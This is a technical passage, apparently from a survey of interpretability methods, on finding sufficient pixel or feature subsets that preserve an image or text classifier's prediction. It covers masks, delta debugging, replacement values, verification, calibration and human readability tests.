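Confidence, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no principled way to set the two penalties, and masks made with different settings are hard to compare. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, removed the trade-off by fixing the area. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the picture, they look for the smooth mask of that area that gives the class the highest score:

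$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\arg\max}\ \Phi(x_m).$$

$\Phi$ is the class score before the network converts it to a probability, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sufficiently smooth masks. They repeat this for several areas and report the smallest that reaches a target score $\Phi_0$:

$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(x_{m_a}) \geq \Phi_0\}.$$

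Their target was the score of the full picture.

The method holds the mask's area steady during gradient descent by sorting the mask values and comparing them with those of a perfect mask. For a picture of five pixels and an area of 40%, the perfect sorted mask is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9) has a squared distance of 0.24 from it. The loss includes a large multiple of this distance as a penalty, which pushes the mask towards the right area and towards values of 0 and 1.

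The mask is smooth because each cell of a coarse grid spreads into a disc with soft edges. Where discs overlap, the mask takes the largest value (in practice a smooth approximation to it). Ordinary blurring would average the values, so a cell that should be fully visible would be only partly visible.

The mask this search reports may not be the smallest smooth mask that reaches the target, because gradient descent can miss the best mask and Fong and colleagues tested only six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image. A result of 20% means that the search failed at 10% and succeeded at 20%. At 224 × 224 pixels, the smallest of these masks covers about 2,500 pixels. They also found that part of an image can score higher than the whole, as the best 15% of a porcupine photograph did. The CIFAR-10 networks were likewise more confident on the pixels that SIS kept than on full images, so the effect occurs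 with both smooth masks and scattered pixels.

### What smooth regions and scattered dots can miss

The two kinds of smoothness produce masks of different shapes. In the supplement to the 2019 paper, Fong and colleagues compare both methods on 60 ImageNet pictures. The 2017 masks consistently form one connected region and miss a second object of the same class, while the 2019 masks can split into several pieces. Some of the 2017 masks cover none of the object. The comparison used VGG16 for the 2019 method and GoogLeNet for the 2017 method, so the networks may account for part of the difference.

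A smooth mask can miss a small cue. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method failed on very small objects, which they attribute to its penalties on mask area and roughness. A line of source text in the corner of a horse picture might be lost in the same way. A smooth mask also cannot separate a fine pattern from an irrelevant one in the same place, as Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. If a surgeon's ink runs across a mole, the mask has to keep both, and the auditor cannot tell which one mattered.

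Pixelwise removal has no such limit on size or shape, but it can produce patterns that were not in the photograph. Kolek and colleagues define an explanation artefact as an edge in the masked picture that is not in the original, and they warn that such edges can form a pattern that triggers the label. When only a few dozen isolated pixels remain on a flat background, almost all the edges in the picture are new.

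ShearletX rewrites the picture as a sum of shearlets, small wave-like elements that each have a position, a size and a direction, and then removes some of them, instead of masking pixels or patches. For an idealised continuous image, this provably cannot create an edge that was not already there. The result looks like a sketch made of a few edges and textures from the original. The method could separate ink from skin, but its output isn't a subset of the original pixels, and colours that the classifier does not need may change.

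Carter and colleagues defend pixelwise removal by arguing that a method that favours neat regions will make a classifier look more sensible than it is. If a network relies on scattered pixels, a smooth mask will hide that from the auditor. This is a sound criticism of smooth masks, but pixelwise removal is also biased. It favours whichever combination of isolated pixels raises the confidence most, including combinations that work through artificial edges.

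A third approach removes square patches. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided ImageNet pictures into a 7 × 7 grid and looked for small sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original confidence. They used beam search, which builds several candidate sets in parallel, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps the sets with the highest confidence. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) uses the same 7 × 7 grid and explains that coarse patches help avoid adversarial effects.

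On a VGG network, beam search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the image, for about 80% of the 50,000 validation images. Choosing patches with I-GOS, an optimised-mask method, or Grad-CAM, a heatmap that weights the network's last internal maps by their gradients, produced such a set for only about 50% of the images on the same network. For about 30% of the images, an auditor relying on either heatmap would therefore have wrongly concluded that the classifier needed more than a fifth of the image.

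### Delta debugging

Delta debugging is a method for finding faults in software. It cuts a long input that crashes a program into pieces and discards any piece that can be removed without stopping the crash. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to image classifiers without using gradients, preserving the predicted label instead of a crash.

This search removes units inside the network instead of pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, small grids that each record where one learned pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, they are patch tokens, the lists of numbers that represent image patches at the input to the network's final block. Removing a unit means setting its numbers to zero. A set of units counts as sufficient if the original label still scores highest, whatever its confidence.

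Khadka and colleagues illustrate the search with eight units, where the label depends only on units 2 and 4 and needs both. The search first splits the units into halves. Removing units 1 to 4 changes the label but removing 5 to 8 does not, so the search discards 5 to 8. Removing either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4 changes the label, so the search moves on to single units and discards unit 1. After another round of splitting, it discards unit 3. Removing either remaining unit changes the label, so the search stops and returns 2 and 4.

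The result is 1-minimal, which means removing any one unit changes the label. Like a subset from the exhaustive SIS search, it may not be the smallest sufficient set.

For networks whose final layer adds up the contributions of the feature maps, Khadka and colleagues use a faster search that tests each map once. They claim the same guarantee for it, but the claim does not hold in general. Suppose three feature maps contribute 3, 2 and −4 to the predicted label's lead over the only other label, for a total of 1. Removing the first would make the lead −2 and removing the second would make it −1, so the search keeps both. Removing the third raises the lead to 5, so the search discards it and stops. The first map can now be removed too, because the second alone gives a lead of 2. Repeating the pass until it removes nothing more would restore the guarantee.

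The table compares DD-CAM with Grad-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet pictures. A heatmap's size is its total brightness on a normalised scale, and smaller values mean a more compact highlight.

| Networks | Heatmap size, DD-CAM | Heatmap size, Grad-CAM | Seconds, DD-CAM | Seconds, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, one final layer | 0.214 | 0.252 | 1.54 | 0.024 |
| Convolutional, several final layers | 0.217 | 0.257 | 1.83 | 0.011 |
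| Vision transformers | 0.201 | 0.230 | 1.93 | 0.042 |

DD-CAM's heatmaps are 13% to 15% smaller and take roughly 45 to 165 times as long to compute. Some other gradient methods gave smaller heatmaps than DD-CAM on the last two groups, but the regions they highlighted preserved the prediction less well. Khadka and colleagues report heatmap size, not the number of units kept, so these figures can't be compared with the percentages of pixels from SIS.

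One test compared heatmaps for 1,000 chest X-rays with boxes that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease. The score was the area where highlight and box overlapped, divided by the total area they covered. DD-CAM scored highest, at 0.263, followed by Recipro-CAM, which also works without gradients, at 0.181. The best gradient method, Layer-CAM, scored 0.137, and Grad-CAM scored 0.060. Two other gradient-free methods, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, did no better than Grad-CAM, so avoiding gradients cannot by itself explain DD-CAM's result.

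A high score of this kind doesn't by itself show that a heatmap method is suited to a shortcut audit, because the score measures how well the highlights agree with radiologists. If a classifier relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, an accurate heatmap would highlight the marker and score zero.

DD-CAM's positions are also less exact than those of a pixel search. A cell in the last layer of a convolutional network draws on a large part of the picture, and enlarging a small grid to full size always gives smooth blobs. A further problem with transformers is that the search never removes the class token, an extra token in which the network gathers information for its answer. By the final block, this token already holds information from all the patches, so a few patch tokens may look sufficient when most of the evidence is in the class token.

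### Where the pixels lie on CIFAR-10

Two searches can disagree even when both remove single pixels, and the disagreement shows up when an auditor adds the subsets together across pictures. Carter and colleagues did this with heatmaps that show, for each pixel position, the fraction of pictures whose subset includes it. An auditor might conclude that the network ignores the objects if the bright areas fall away from where objects usually are.

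For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the exhaustive search left pixels concentrated along the bottom border. Carter and colleagues suspected that the way their code broke ties caused this. When a network's confidence is close to 100%, removing any one of hundreds of pixels can leave exactly the same confidence, so the code has to choose among them by a fixed rule. A rule that always takes the first tied pixel, counting row by row from the top, would remove the top of the image first and the bottom last.

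To test this, they added random noise with a variance of $10^{-12}$ to the network's outputs at every step and ran the search three times on each of 1,000 test pictures. The remaining pixels moved away from the bottom border and towards the centre, even though the noise was far too small to matter to the classification. The noise has a typical magnitude of one millionth, so it reorders pixels whose effects differ by about that much as well as exact ties.

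The gradient search gave yet another pattern when Carter and colleagues ran it on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, removing one pixel at a time. The subsets were concentrated at the edges of the images, which the exhaustive search had not found for ResNet18. Batch size cannot explain the difference, because both searches removed single pixels. The two sets of heatmaps do not show quite the same thing, since one shows the last 5% of pixels and the other shows subsets that reach 0.99 confidence, but Carter and colleagues attribute the difference to the search method.

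They do not explain why the gradient search favours edges. This may be because pixels near the centre, where the object usually is, have larger and less stable gradients. The search always removes the pixel with the highest predicted gain, so over a thousand steps a pixel whose gradient varies widely has more chances to rank first and be removed. A pixel at the edge with a gradient near zero would remain longer. Running the search on pictures with the object moved to a corner could test this explanation.

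Carter and colleagues defend the subsets on the grounds that every one passed the confidence check. For the same reason, they consider the heatmaps an accurate picture of what is sufficient.

The defence holds for each subset separately, but a heatmap adds up one subset per picture, and a picture may have many sufficient subsets. The check confirms that the chosen subset is sufficient, but it provides no evidence that this subset is typical of the sufficient ones or that the network relies more on those pixels.

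In the earlier example of a classifier with two copies of a source tag, the search removed one feature at a time, so it dropped the first tag and returned the second. If it broke the tie the same way on a thousand such photographs, the heatmap would show only the second tag. All thousand subsets would pass the check, but the classifier's apparent preference for that tag's corner would come entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

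### The border pixels on ImageNet

The same problem affects one of Carter and colleagues' findings. They plotted the subsets for 1,000 random ImageNet validation pictures, using Inception v3 and a threshold of 0.9, and found pixels concentrated along the borders. Objects in ImageNet are often near the centre, so Carter and colleagues conclude that the network "relies heavily on image backgrounds" and fails to focus on the features that matter.

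This finding comes from the gradient search alone, because the exhaustive search is too slow for pictures of this size. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search also produced subsets concentrated at the edges, while a slower search of the same network did not. The border pattern on ImageNet could therefore come from the network, the search or both, and the heatmap does not show which. The heatmap does establish that many ImageNet pictures have a sufficient subset with a large share of its pixels near the border. This fact about the network is surprising, but it is much weaker than the claim that the network relies on the background.

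Fong and colleagues report that their fixed-area masks tend to cover objects tightly, and that foreground or distinctive parts, such as a dog's nose, are usually enough to preserve the score. This does not refute the border finding, because they used a different network and blurred the rest of the picture instead of setting it to the average colour. But it shows that a search that favours smooth regions can find sufficient evidence on the object in the same benchmark where the gradient search found it at the border.

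An auditor could test the border claim with a reasonable amount of computation by using blocks of pixels as features. A 299 × 299 picture divides exactly into 23 × 23 = 529 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels. The exhaustive search would then need 529 × 530 / 2 = 140,185 trials per picture, about a quarter of what it needs for a CIFAR-10 picture, though each trial takes longer on the larger network. If the auditor also ran the gradient search on these blocks and broke ties at random in both searches, the main difference between them would be the ranking method. If only the gradient search favoured the border, the pattern would be an effect of the search. If both did, the claim about the network would have better support, although the replacement value they share could cause the same error in both.

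## Choosing the replacement value and the confidence threshold

An auditor has to choose a replacement value and a confidence threshold τ before the search starts, and both affect which subsets count as sufficient.

### Why something must replace a removed pixel

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an auditor can remove a pixel only by replacing its value with another, which the network processes as a colour. An average CIFAR-10 subset keeps about 2.5% of the pixels, and the rest of the picture is flat grey. Nothing in the training data looks like this, so the input is out-of-distribution. The network's confidence on it may be arbitrary, because training never corrected its answers on such pictures.

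In a control experiment, Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% of the pixels in 2,000 newly collected pictures, divided equally among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and left the rest grey. ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 labelled exactly 10.00% of the pictures correctly in all five training runs, which is the score a network would get by giving every picture the same label. These networks probably have a default label for mostly grey pictures, which would make it easier for a search to find a subset of pixels that supports that label.

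The search also cannot test whether a pixel matters if it already has the replacement colour, because removing it changes nothing. MNIST digits, for example, are white on black, and a network might recognise a 0 partly by the black space in the middle. If the replacement value is black, the search cannot remove that space.

### What each replacement lets through

Filling the removed area with the average colour hides all its detail but leaves a flat area with sharp edges around the remaining pixels. Noise, which gives each removed pixel a random colour, also hides the detail, but it adds a fine texture, and the classifier's confidence can change from one random draw to the next.

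Blur looks more natural but hides less, because colours and coarse shapes survive. When a small region is sufficient against a blurred background, it may supply only the detail, while the blurred parts of the object supply the other evidence.

Generated infill uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content. The picture may look realistic, but some of the evidence in it comes from the generator. If an auditor keeps only the ruler from a photograph of a melanoma, a generator trained on similar photographs might add a melanoma next to it. The classifier would give the right answer, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the ruler alone was enough.

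Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how replacements affect image classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed patches of 16 × 16 pixels, either at random or in order of saliency. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters. For ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, they instead dropped the patches' tokens before the first attention layer and kept the remaining tokens' original position codes.

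When the researchers blacked out half of each picture at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently in response to the grid of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, and by the time a quarter of the picture was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. ViT-S's predictions mostly stayed the same, and those that changed usually moved to a related class.

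Dropping tokens explains only part of this difference. ViT-S with blacked-out patches also did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with dropped tokens, so the architecture must matter too. Inception v3, which Carter and colleagues audited on ImageNet, showed the same weakness as ResNet-50.

Changing the colour did not help. The average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel all gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias without removing it, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly make out the label by eye when they blurred an entire picture.

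The bias also affected explanations from LIME, a method that switches patches on and off at random and estimates how much each contributes to the answer. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours and compared the most important patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the patches agreed barely more than random selections. When they removed the patches LIME had ranked highest, the network's answers changed about as fast as when they removed random ones.

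For most pictures, this bias makes sufficient subsets harder to find, because masking makes the network less likely to predict the original label. But the search also determines the mask's shape, and for a label such as "crossword puzzle" the mask itself could provide the evidence. The experiment used square patches, so it does not show which labels masking scattered pixels would favour.

Dropping tokens removes the need to choose a replacement colour, but it works only for whole patches and only in transformers. The gradient search cannot use it directly, because each patch must be either fully kept or fully dropped. The exhaustive search can use it. A 224 × 224 picture has 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so testing every single patch and every pair would need 19,306 trials.

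### Removing words from text

Language networks can come closer to representing a missing input, since many learn a special mask token during training (some protein models have a similar neutral symbol). In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two such networks, BERT and RoBERTa. They used two tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST-2). They trained ten copies of each network for each task, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement.

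Inserting the mask token and blocking the network's attention to the removed words worked best. Replacing each word's embedding with zeros gave accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than the mask token. Averaging the network's predictions over words proposed by a language model, a method similar to generated infill, was often more than 10 points below the best. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign that the inputs are less familiar to the network. That interpretation is doubtful for generated words, because a fluent replacement can change the sentence's meaning and so lower accuracy even when the input is familiar.

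Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar inputs because people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from data. Suppose a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an auditor replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The output then depends largely on the network's random initial values. Another objection, which is common, is that nobody can tell whether the confidence fell because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no ambiguity for one trained network, since the features changed and so did the output.

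Their remedy, counterfactual training, adds a second copy of every training example with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This improved accuracy on shortened inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost removed the differences between replacements, but it lowered accuracy on complete inputs by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Jain and colleagues similarly found that black patches disrupted ResNet-50's predictions much less after it was trained on pictures with half their patches removed.

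Counterfactual training also made sufficient subsets harder to find on SNLI. Hase and colleagues used random search to find the best subsets containing 5% to 50% of the words. Ordinary networks were on average 1.54 points more confident on these subsets than on the full text, while the retrained networks were 15.38 points less confident. Much of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI therefore seems to have come from how the ordinary networks reacted to unfamiliar inputs. Retraining made little difference to this measure on the four other datasets in the main comparison, so the SNLI result is a reason to test for the problem in each audit rather than an estimate of its usual size.

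The retrained network is also a different model. Its subsets may be more trustworthy, but they do not show what the original classifier used.

### Three meanings of sufficiency

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficient subset. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the classifier's label for input $x$, and let $(x_S; z)$ be the input that takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$.

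A subset is sufficient for one replacement $z$, such as an entirely grey picture, if

$$\hat y(x_S; z) = \hat y(x).$$

It is sufficient on average over a distribution $D$ of replacements if the label survives with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure rate that the auditor accepts:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[\hat y(z) = \hat y(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

It is sufficient for every replacement within a range $R$ if

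$$\hat y(x_S; z) = \hat y(x) \quad \text{for all } z \in R.$$

The range might include every possible picture, or only those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. SIS and Batched Gradient SIS use a single replacement and require a confidence of at least τ. The other two definitions can use the same threshold instead of requiring the label to stay the same.

The earlier six-feature classifier shows how the definitions differ. Its score is $-3 + 4x_1x_2 + 3x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_5 - x_6$, and every feature equals 1. Let τ be 0.97, which corresponds to a score of 3.476. The subset {1, 2, 3} is still sufficient when 0 replaces the other features, because its score is then 4.0.

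If features 4, 5 and 6 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, six of the eight combinations reach the threshold. The two that fail have feature 6 present and feature 4 absent. The subset is therefore sufficient on average if the auditor accepts a 25% failure rate, but not for every replacement between 0 and 1. Adding feature 4 to the subset makes it sufficient for every such replacement, because the lowest possible score is then 3.5, which gives a confidence of 0.971.

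A subset that passes one of these tests can fail another. The table gives the share of MNIST pictures on which subsets from three search methods kept the original label. The Anchors method looks for features that nearly always preserve the label when the others vary at random. For the test with small changes, an attack algorithm looked for the most damaging change of at most 0.12 to each removed pixel.

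| Search method | Average subset (% of picture) | Label kept, small changes (%) | Label kept, random values (%) | Label kept, all zeros (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98 | 97.51 | 91.06 | 16.06 |
| SIS | 2.35 | 98.08 | 90.72 | 46.10 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 40.36 | 97.56 | 94.11 | 16.72 |

The test with small changes considers a whole range of replacements, but that range may be too narrow to make the test strict. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, a change of 0.12 leaves the digit easy to read. If the classifier keeps the same label under every such change to the whole picture, even an empty subset passes. The scores of about 98% for all three methods are therefore weak evidence about the pixels they chose. A claim that a subset is sufficient for every replacement means very little unless the auditor states the range.

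### Checking every replacement with a verifier

Sampling cannot prove that a subset is sufficient for every replacement, because an untested replacement might still change the label. A program called a verifier can prove this. In a ReLU network, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs 0, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to these states and discards any case in which the possible values cannot change the label. It stops when it proves that no replacement changes the label, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

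Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, describe the standard way to find a small verified subset.

1. Fix every feature at its original value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in the range, and ask the verifier whether the label is still certain.
3. If it is, leave the feature free. Otherwise fix it again.
4. Repeat with the next feature until each has had one turn.

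With τ at 0.97 and a range from 0 to 1, freeing feature 1, 2 or 3 of the six-feature classifier lets the score fall far below the threshold, so all three stay fixed. Freeing feature 4 lets the score fall to 3.2, which is also too low. Feature 5 can stay free because the score never falls below 3.5, and feature 6 can stay free because its original value was already the worst one for the label. The fixed features are therefore {1, 2, 3, 4}.

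One pass is enough to ensure that no remaining feature can be dropped. Freeing more features only adds possible replacements, so a feature that was unsafe to free early on cannot become safe later. This does not hold for a single replacement value, because removing a feature that counts against the label may make another feature unnecessary. As with SIS, a different order might still lead to a smaller subset.

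Bassan, Elboher and colleagues avoid this dependence on order for neural additive models, which have a separate small network for each feature and add up the outputs. Since the features do not interact, the verifier can compute how much each could damage the prediction on its own. Sorting the features by this amount and searching the sorted list gives the smallest possible subset. The table compares this method with ordinary deletion in a fixed order on one medical dataset and two credit datasets.

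| Dataset | Features kept, sorted | Seconds, sorted | Features kept, fixed order | Seconds, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 | 35.6 | 16.58 | 634.9 |
| CREDIT | 3.76 | 132.7 | 12.42 | 473.6 |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 | 317.9 | 15.60 | 146.2 |

The sorted search always found smaller subsets, but on FICO HELOC it took more than twice as long. The researchers also replaced each proof with a check of 1,000 evenly spaced values. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier found only 31% of the resulting subsets on CREDIT and 25% on FICO HELOC to be sufficient.

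*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied verified deletion to a convolutional network for German traffic signs. Free pixels could take any value, and the procedure freed them in groups to save time. When the verifier ran out of time, the procedure treated the subset as insufficient, so the final subsets are sufficient but may be larger than necessary. The program also stored combinations of neuron states it had already ruled out and reused them to speed up later checks where they still applied.

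On the 70 pictures out of 1,000 where there was something to reuse, subsets averaged 844 features with the reuse and 849 without it. SIS subsets on CIFAR-10 averaged only 22 to 26 pixels. The networks and pictures differ, but one would expect subsets to be larger when they have to withstand every possible background instead of a single grey one.

MNIST timings from the same work show how far verifiers are from handling modern image classifiers. The task was to find how much the pixel values could change before the label changed, for a network with two layers of 256 neurons. Reuse cut the average time from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, but the program still finished only 185 of 1,000 pictures within the time limit. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also state that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. For an ImageNet classifier, an auditor has to rely on samples and can report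 only that no tested replacement changed the label.

### Training a network to mark its own subset

Sufficient subset training, which Bassan, Eliav and Gur introduced, builds the search into the classifier. The network gives a label as usual and also a number between 0 and 1 for every feature. Features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network then classifies the input a second time with everything outside the subset replaced. The training loss is

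$$L = L_{pred} + \lambda L_{faith} + \xi L_{card}.$$

$L_{pred}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{faith}$ penalises a second answer that differs from the first, and $L_{card}$ grows with the numbers assigned to the features, which keeps the subset small. The developer sets the weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$. The replacement in the second pass can be a constant, a random draw or the result of an attack, so the developer can train for any of the three meanings of sufficiency.

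On MNIST, the size of the subset depended heavily on the replacement value. Training with random values gave subsets of 0.65% of the picture, or about five pixels, and 99.1% of these subsets kept the label when the other pixels were random. Training with zeros gave subsets of 23.7% of the picture, and 96.5% of these kept the label when the other pixels were zero.

On the larger benchmarks, attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.12. On CIFAR-10, the subsets averaged 13.0% of the picture and kept the label in 90.4% of cases, while accuracy on full pictures fell by 1.96 points. On ImageNet, the subsets averaged 0.46% and kept the label in 80.9% of cases, while accuracy fell by 4.7 points. The network produces its subset along with its answer in a fraction of a millisecond, whereas SIS took 262 seconds per ImageNet picture. But each training step needs about twice the usual computation.

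The same training worked on text, but the subsets were larger. On IMDB film reviews, BERT kept 29.0% of the words when trained with mask tokens and 49.7% when trained with random words. The label stayed the same in 98.1% of cases with mask tokens and 95.7% with random words, and accuracy on the full reviews fell by less than one point.

Sufficient subset training is of limited use for auditing an existing classifier, because it produces a new one that may rely on different features. Unlike SIS, it also has the weakness that the network could learn to signal the class through the positions of the features it keeps. This is possible because the network processes the whole input before it chooses the subset, and training rewards any choice that leads the second pass to the same label.

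### The threshold and calibration

The threshold τ determines how much evidence a subset must contain. It also limits which pictures the auditor can study, since the search runs only on pictures whose full confidence is at least τ. A threshold of 0.99 can be less strict than it sounds because many networks are overconfident. A well-calibrated network would, for example, be right on about 90% of the pictures to which it gives a confidence of 0.9.

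Temperature scaling is a common correction. A network first computes a score $s_j$ for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. The correction divides every score by a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/T}}.$$

If $T$ is greater than 1, the highest probability falls, but the order of the labels stays the same. With two labels, a confidence of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the scores. At $T = 1.5$ it requires a gap of 6.9, which would give a confidence of 0.999 without scaling. Scaling therefore has the same effect as raising the threshold on the original network. With ten labels, the effect is similar but not identical.

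Carter and colleagues applied this correction to one CIFAR-10 network of each type. They chose $T$ on half of the 10,000 test pictures and measured the calibration error on the other half. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pictures with similar confidence. They then repeated the search on the whole test set with τ still at 0.99.

| Network | Calibration error (%) | Average subset (% of picture) | Pictures at or above 0.99 |
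|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 3.91 → 0.91 | 2.36 → 2.94 | 7,829 → 5,805 |
| ResNet18 | 2.49 → 1.00 | 2.53 → 3.54 | 8,596 → 5,934 |
| VGG16 | 4.95 → 1.56 | 2.18 → 8.26 | 9,048 → 23 |

The subsets of the two ResNets grew from about 25 pixels to between 30 and 36, so overconfidence on ordinary pictures explains little of why they are so small. The VGG16 figure is much weaker evidence because it comes from only 23 pictures, about one in 400 of those that qualified before, and these are the ones the network was most certain about. We can't tell from it how large VGG16's subsets would be on the other 9,025 pictures. Carter and colleagues note that the larger subsets still look meaningless.

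For all three networks, the averages before and after scaling cover different sets of pictures. Comparing subset sizes only on the pictures that qualify both times would separate the effect of the stricter test from the change in the sample. For a network like VGG16, the auditor could also lower τ after scaling until a reasonable number of pictures qualify.

Calibration does not make the network's confidence on a masked picture trustworthy. Carter and colleagues chose the temperature using complete photographs, so a calibrated confidence of 0.99 does not measure how often the network is right on pictures that are 97% grey.

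### Checking the settings

Before searching, the auditor should run the classifier on a fully replaced input and record the confidence for every label. The toy melanoma classifier gives a confidence of 0.269 with all its features removed, so at a threshold of 0.25 the search would return an empty subset. A real classifier with the labels "benign" and "malignant" might reasonably call a blank, skin-coloured picture benign. Small subsets for "benign" would then be expected, so the auditor would learn much only from small subsets for "malignant". If the replacement is noise, the auditor should repeat this check over many draws.

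Testing several thresholds takes almost no extra computation. BackSelect does not use τ, so one removal order works for every threshold, and FindSIS continues restoring pixels until the classifier's confidence reaches each threshold in turn. The first subset found at 0.9 is always part or all of the first subset found at 0.99. If the subset at 0.9 is a few pixels of sky and the subset at 0.99 includes most of a traffic light, the auditor should report both.

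A new replacement value requires a new search, because the removal order can change. A faster test is to run the classifier on the subsets from the first search with other backgrounds, such as black, white, noise and blur. A subset that reaches the confidence threshold only on grey may depend on the grey. Failing this test does not prove that the pixels are irrelevant, since the new background could be distorting the network's output, and a new search might find an equally small subset elsewhere. The auditor should choose the replacements and thresholds before looking at any subsets, because it would otherwise be easy to keep the combination that makes the classifier look worst.

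## Whether the subset predicts the label and whether people can read it

Carter and colleagues say that a classifier overinterprets its input when the kept pixels predict the label in unseen pictures but mean nothing to people. To test whether the pixels predict the label, they trained new networks on the kept pixels alone. To test whether people could read the pixels, they asked four volunteers to name what the pixels showed.

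### The human test on CIFAR-10

The test used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, ten from each class, that the networks had labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99. The researchers kept the 5%, 30% or 50% of pixels that came last in the removal order and masked the rest. Each volunteer saw all 100 pictures with 5% of the pixels, then with 30%, then with 50%, and picked one of the ten class names each time. The volunteers had no practice pictures.

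| Pixels kept | Average human accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (51 pixels) | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| 30% (307 pixels) | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% (512 pixels) | 68.2 | 3.6 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Carter and colleagues suggest that people beat this when shown 5% of the pixels because colours give hints, such as blue for an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. They compare the scores with a human accuracy of about 94% on complete pictures, but that figure comes from someone else's earlier test, not from these volunteers.

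Four people is a small sample, but it is enough to establish a gap this large. If the reported spread is a sample standard deviation, the 95% interval for people's average accuracy on the 5% subsets runs from about 12% to 27%, while the networks correctly classified more than 92% of test pictures reduced to subsets of the same size. The interval accounts for differences between people but not for the choice of the 100 pictures.

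The comparison favors the networks. The search picked pixels that keep a network's confidence high, with no equivalent selection for people, and the sample contained only pictures that the networks had classified correctly.

A more serious problem is that scattered pixels from a real object, such as brown pixels from a horse's flank, can be relevant even when people can't read them. The volunteers got almost a third of the pictures wrong with half the pixels in place, even though much of the object is normally still there.

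Carter and colleagues report no control in which people saw randomly chosen pixels. Such a control would have separated the effect of sparseness from the effect of the search. If volunteers also scored about 19% on a random 5% of pixels, the low score would only show that people are bad at reading sparse pictures. An auditor could easily add this control and a practice round. It would also help to show each subset again with the gaps filled by averaging the nearest kept pixels. This uses no information from the removed pixels, but it may turn scattered dots into a recognisable blur.

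Human accuracy rose with the share of pixels kept ($R^2 = 0.94$), so Carter and colleagues treat subset size as a rough guide to how much meaning a subset contains. That is reasonable within one search method but does not carry over to subsets of other shapes, since 51 pixels in one block might show a dog's face. They also describe their 10% ImageNet subsets as indiscernible to people, but the volunteers saw only CIFAR-10 images, and a 10% ImageNet subset has thousands of pixels.

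The readers of specialised pictures should be specialists. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed two radiologists 50 chest X-rays with the regions that four methods had selected, in random order. The radiologists ranked the methods by whether the regions gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. One method had an average rank of 1.08, so both radiologists put it first almost every time. Even the top-ranked regions might not be enough for a diagnosis, so an audit should also ask the readers to make one.

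### Training new networks on the subsets

The retraining test has four steps.

1. Run BackSelect on every training and test picture for the class that the original network predicts, and keep the last 5% of the pixels (10% on ImageNet).
2. Set all the other pixels to 0.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training pictures and their true labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test pictures.

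These subsets keep a fixed share of the input, so they are not exactly the sufficient subsets that FindSIS returns. On CIFAR-10, 5% is about twice the average size of a sufficient subset at a threshold of 0.99.

Carter and colleagues trained five new networks of each type. For comparison, they trained others on pixels chosen at random from each picture. All figures in the table are percentage accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set.

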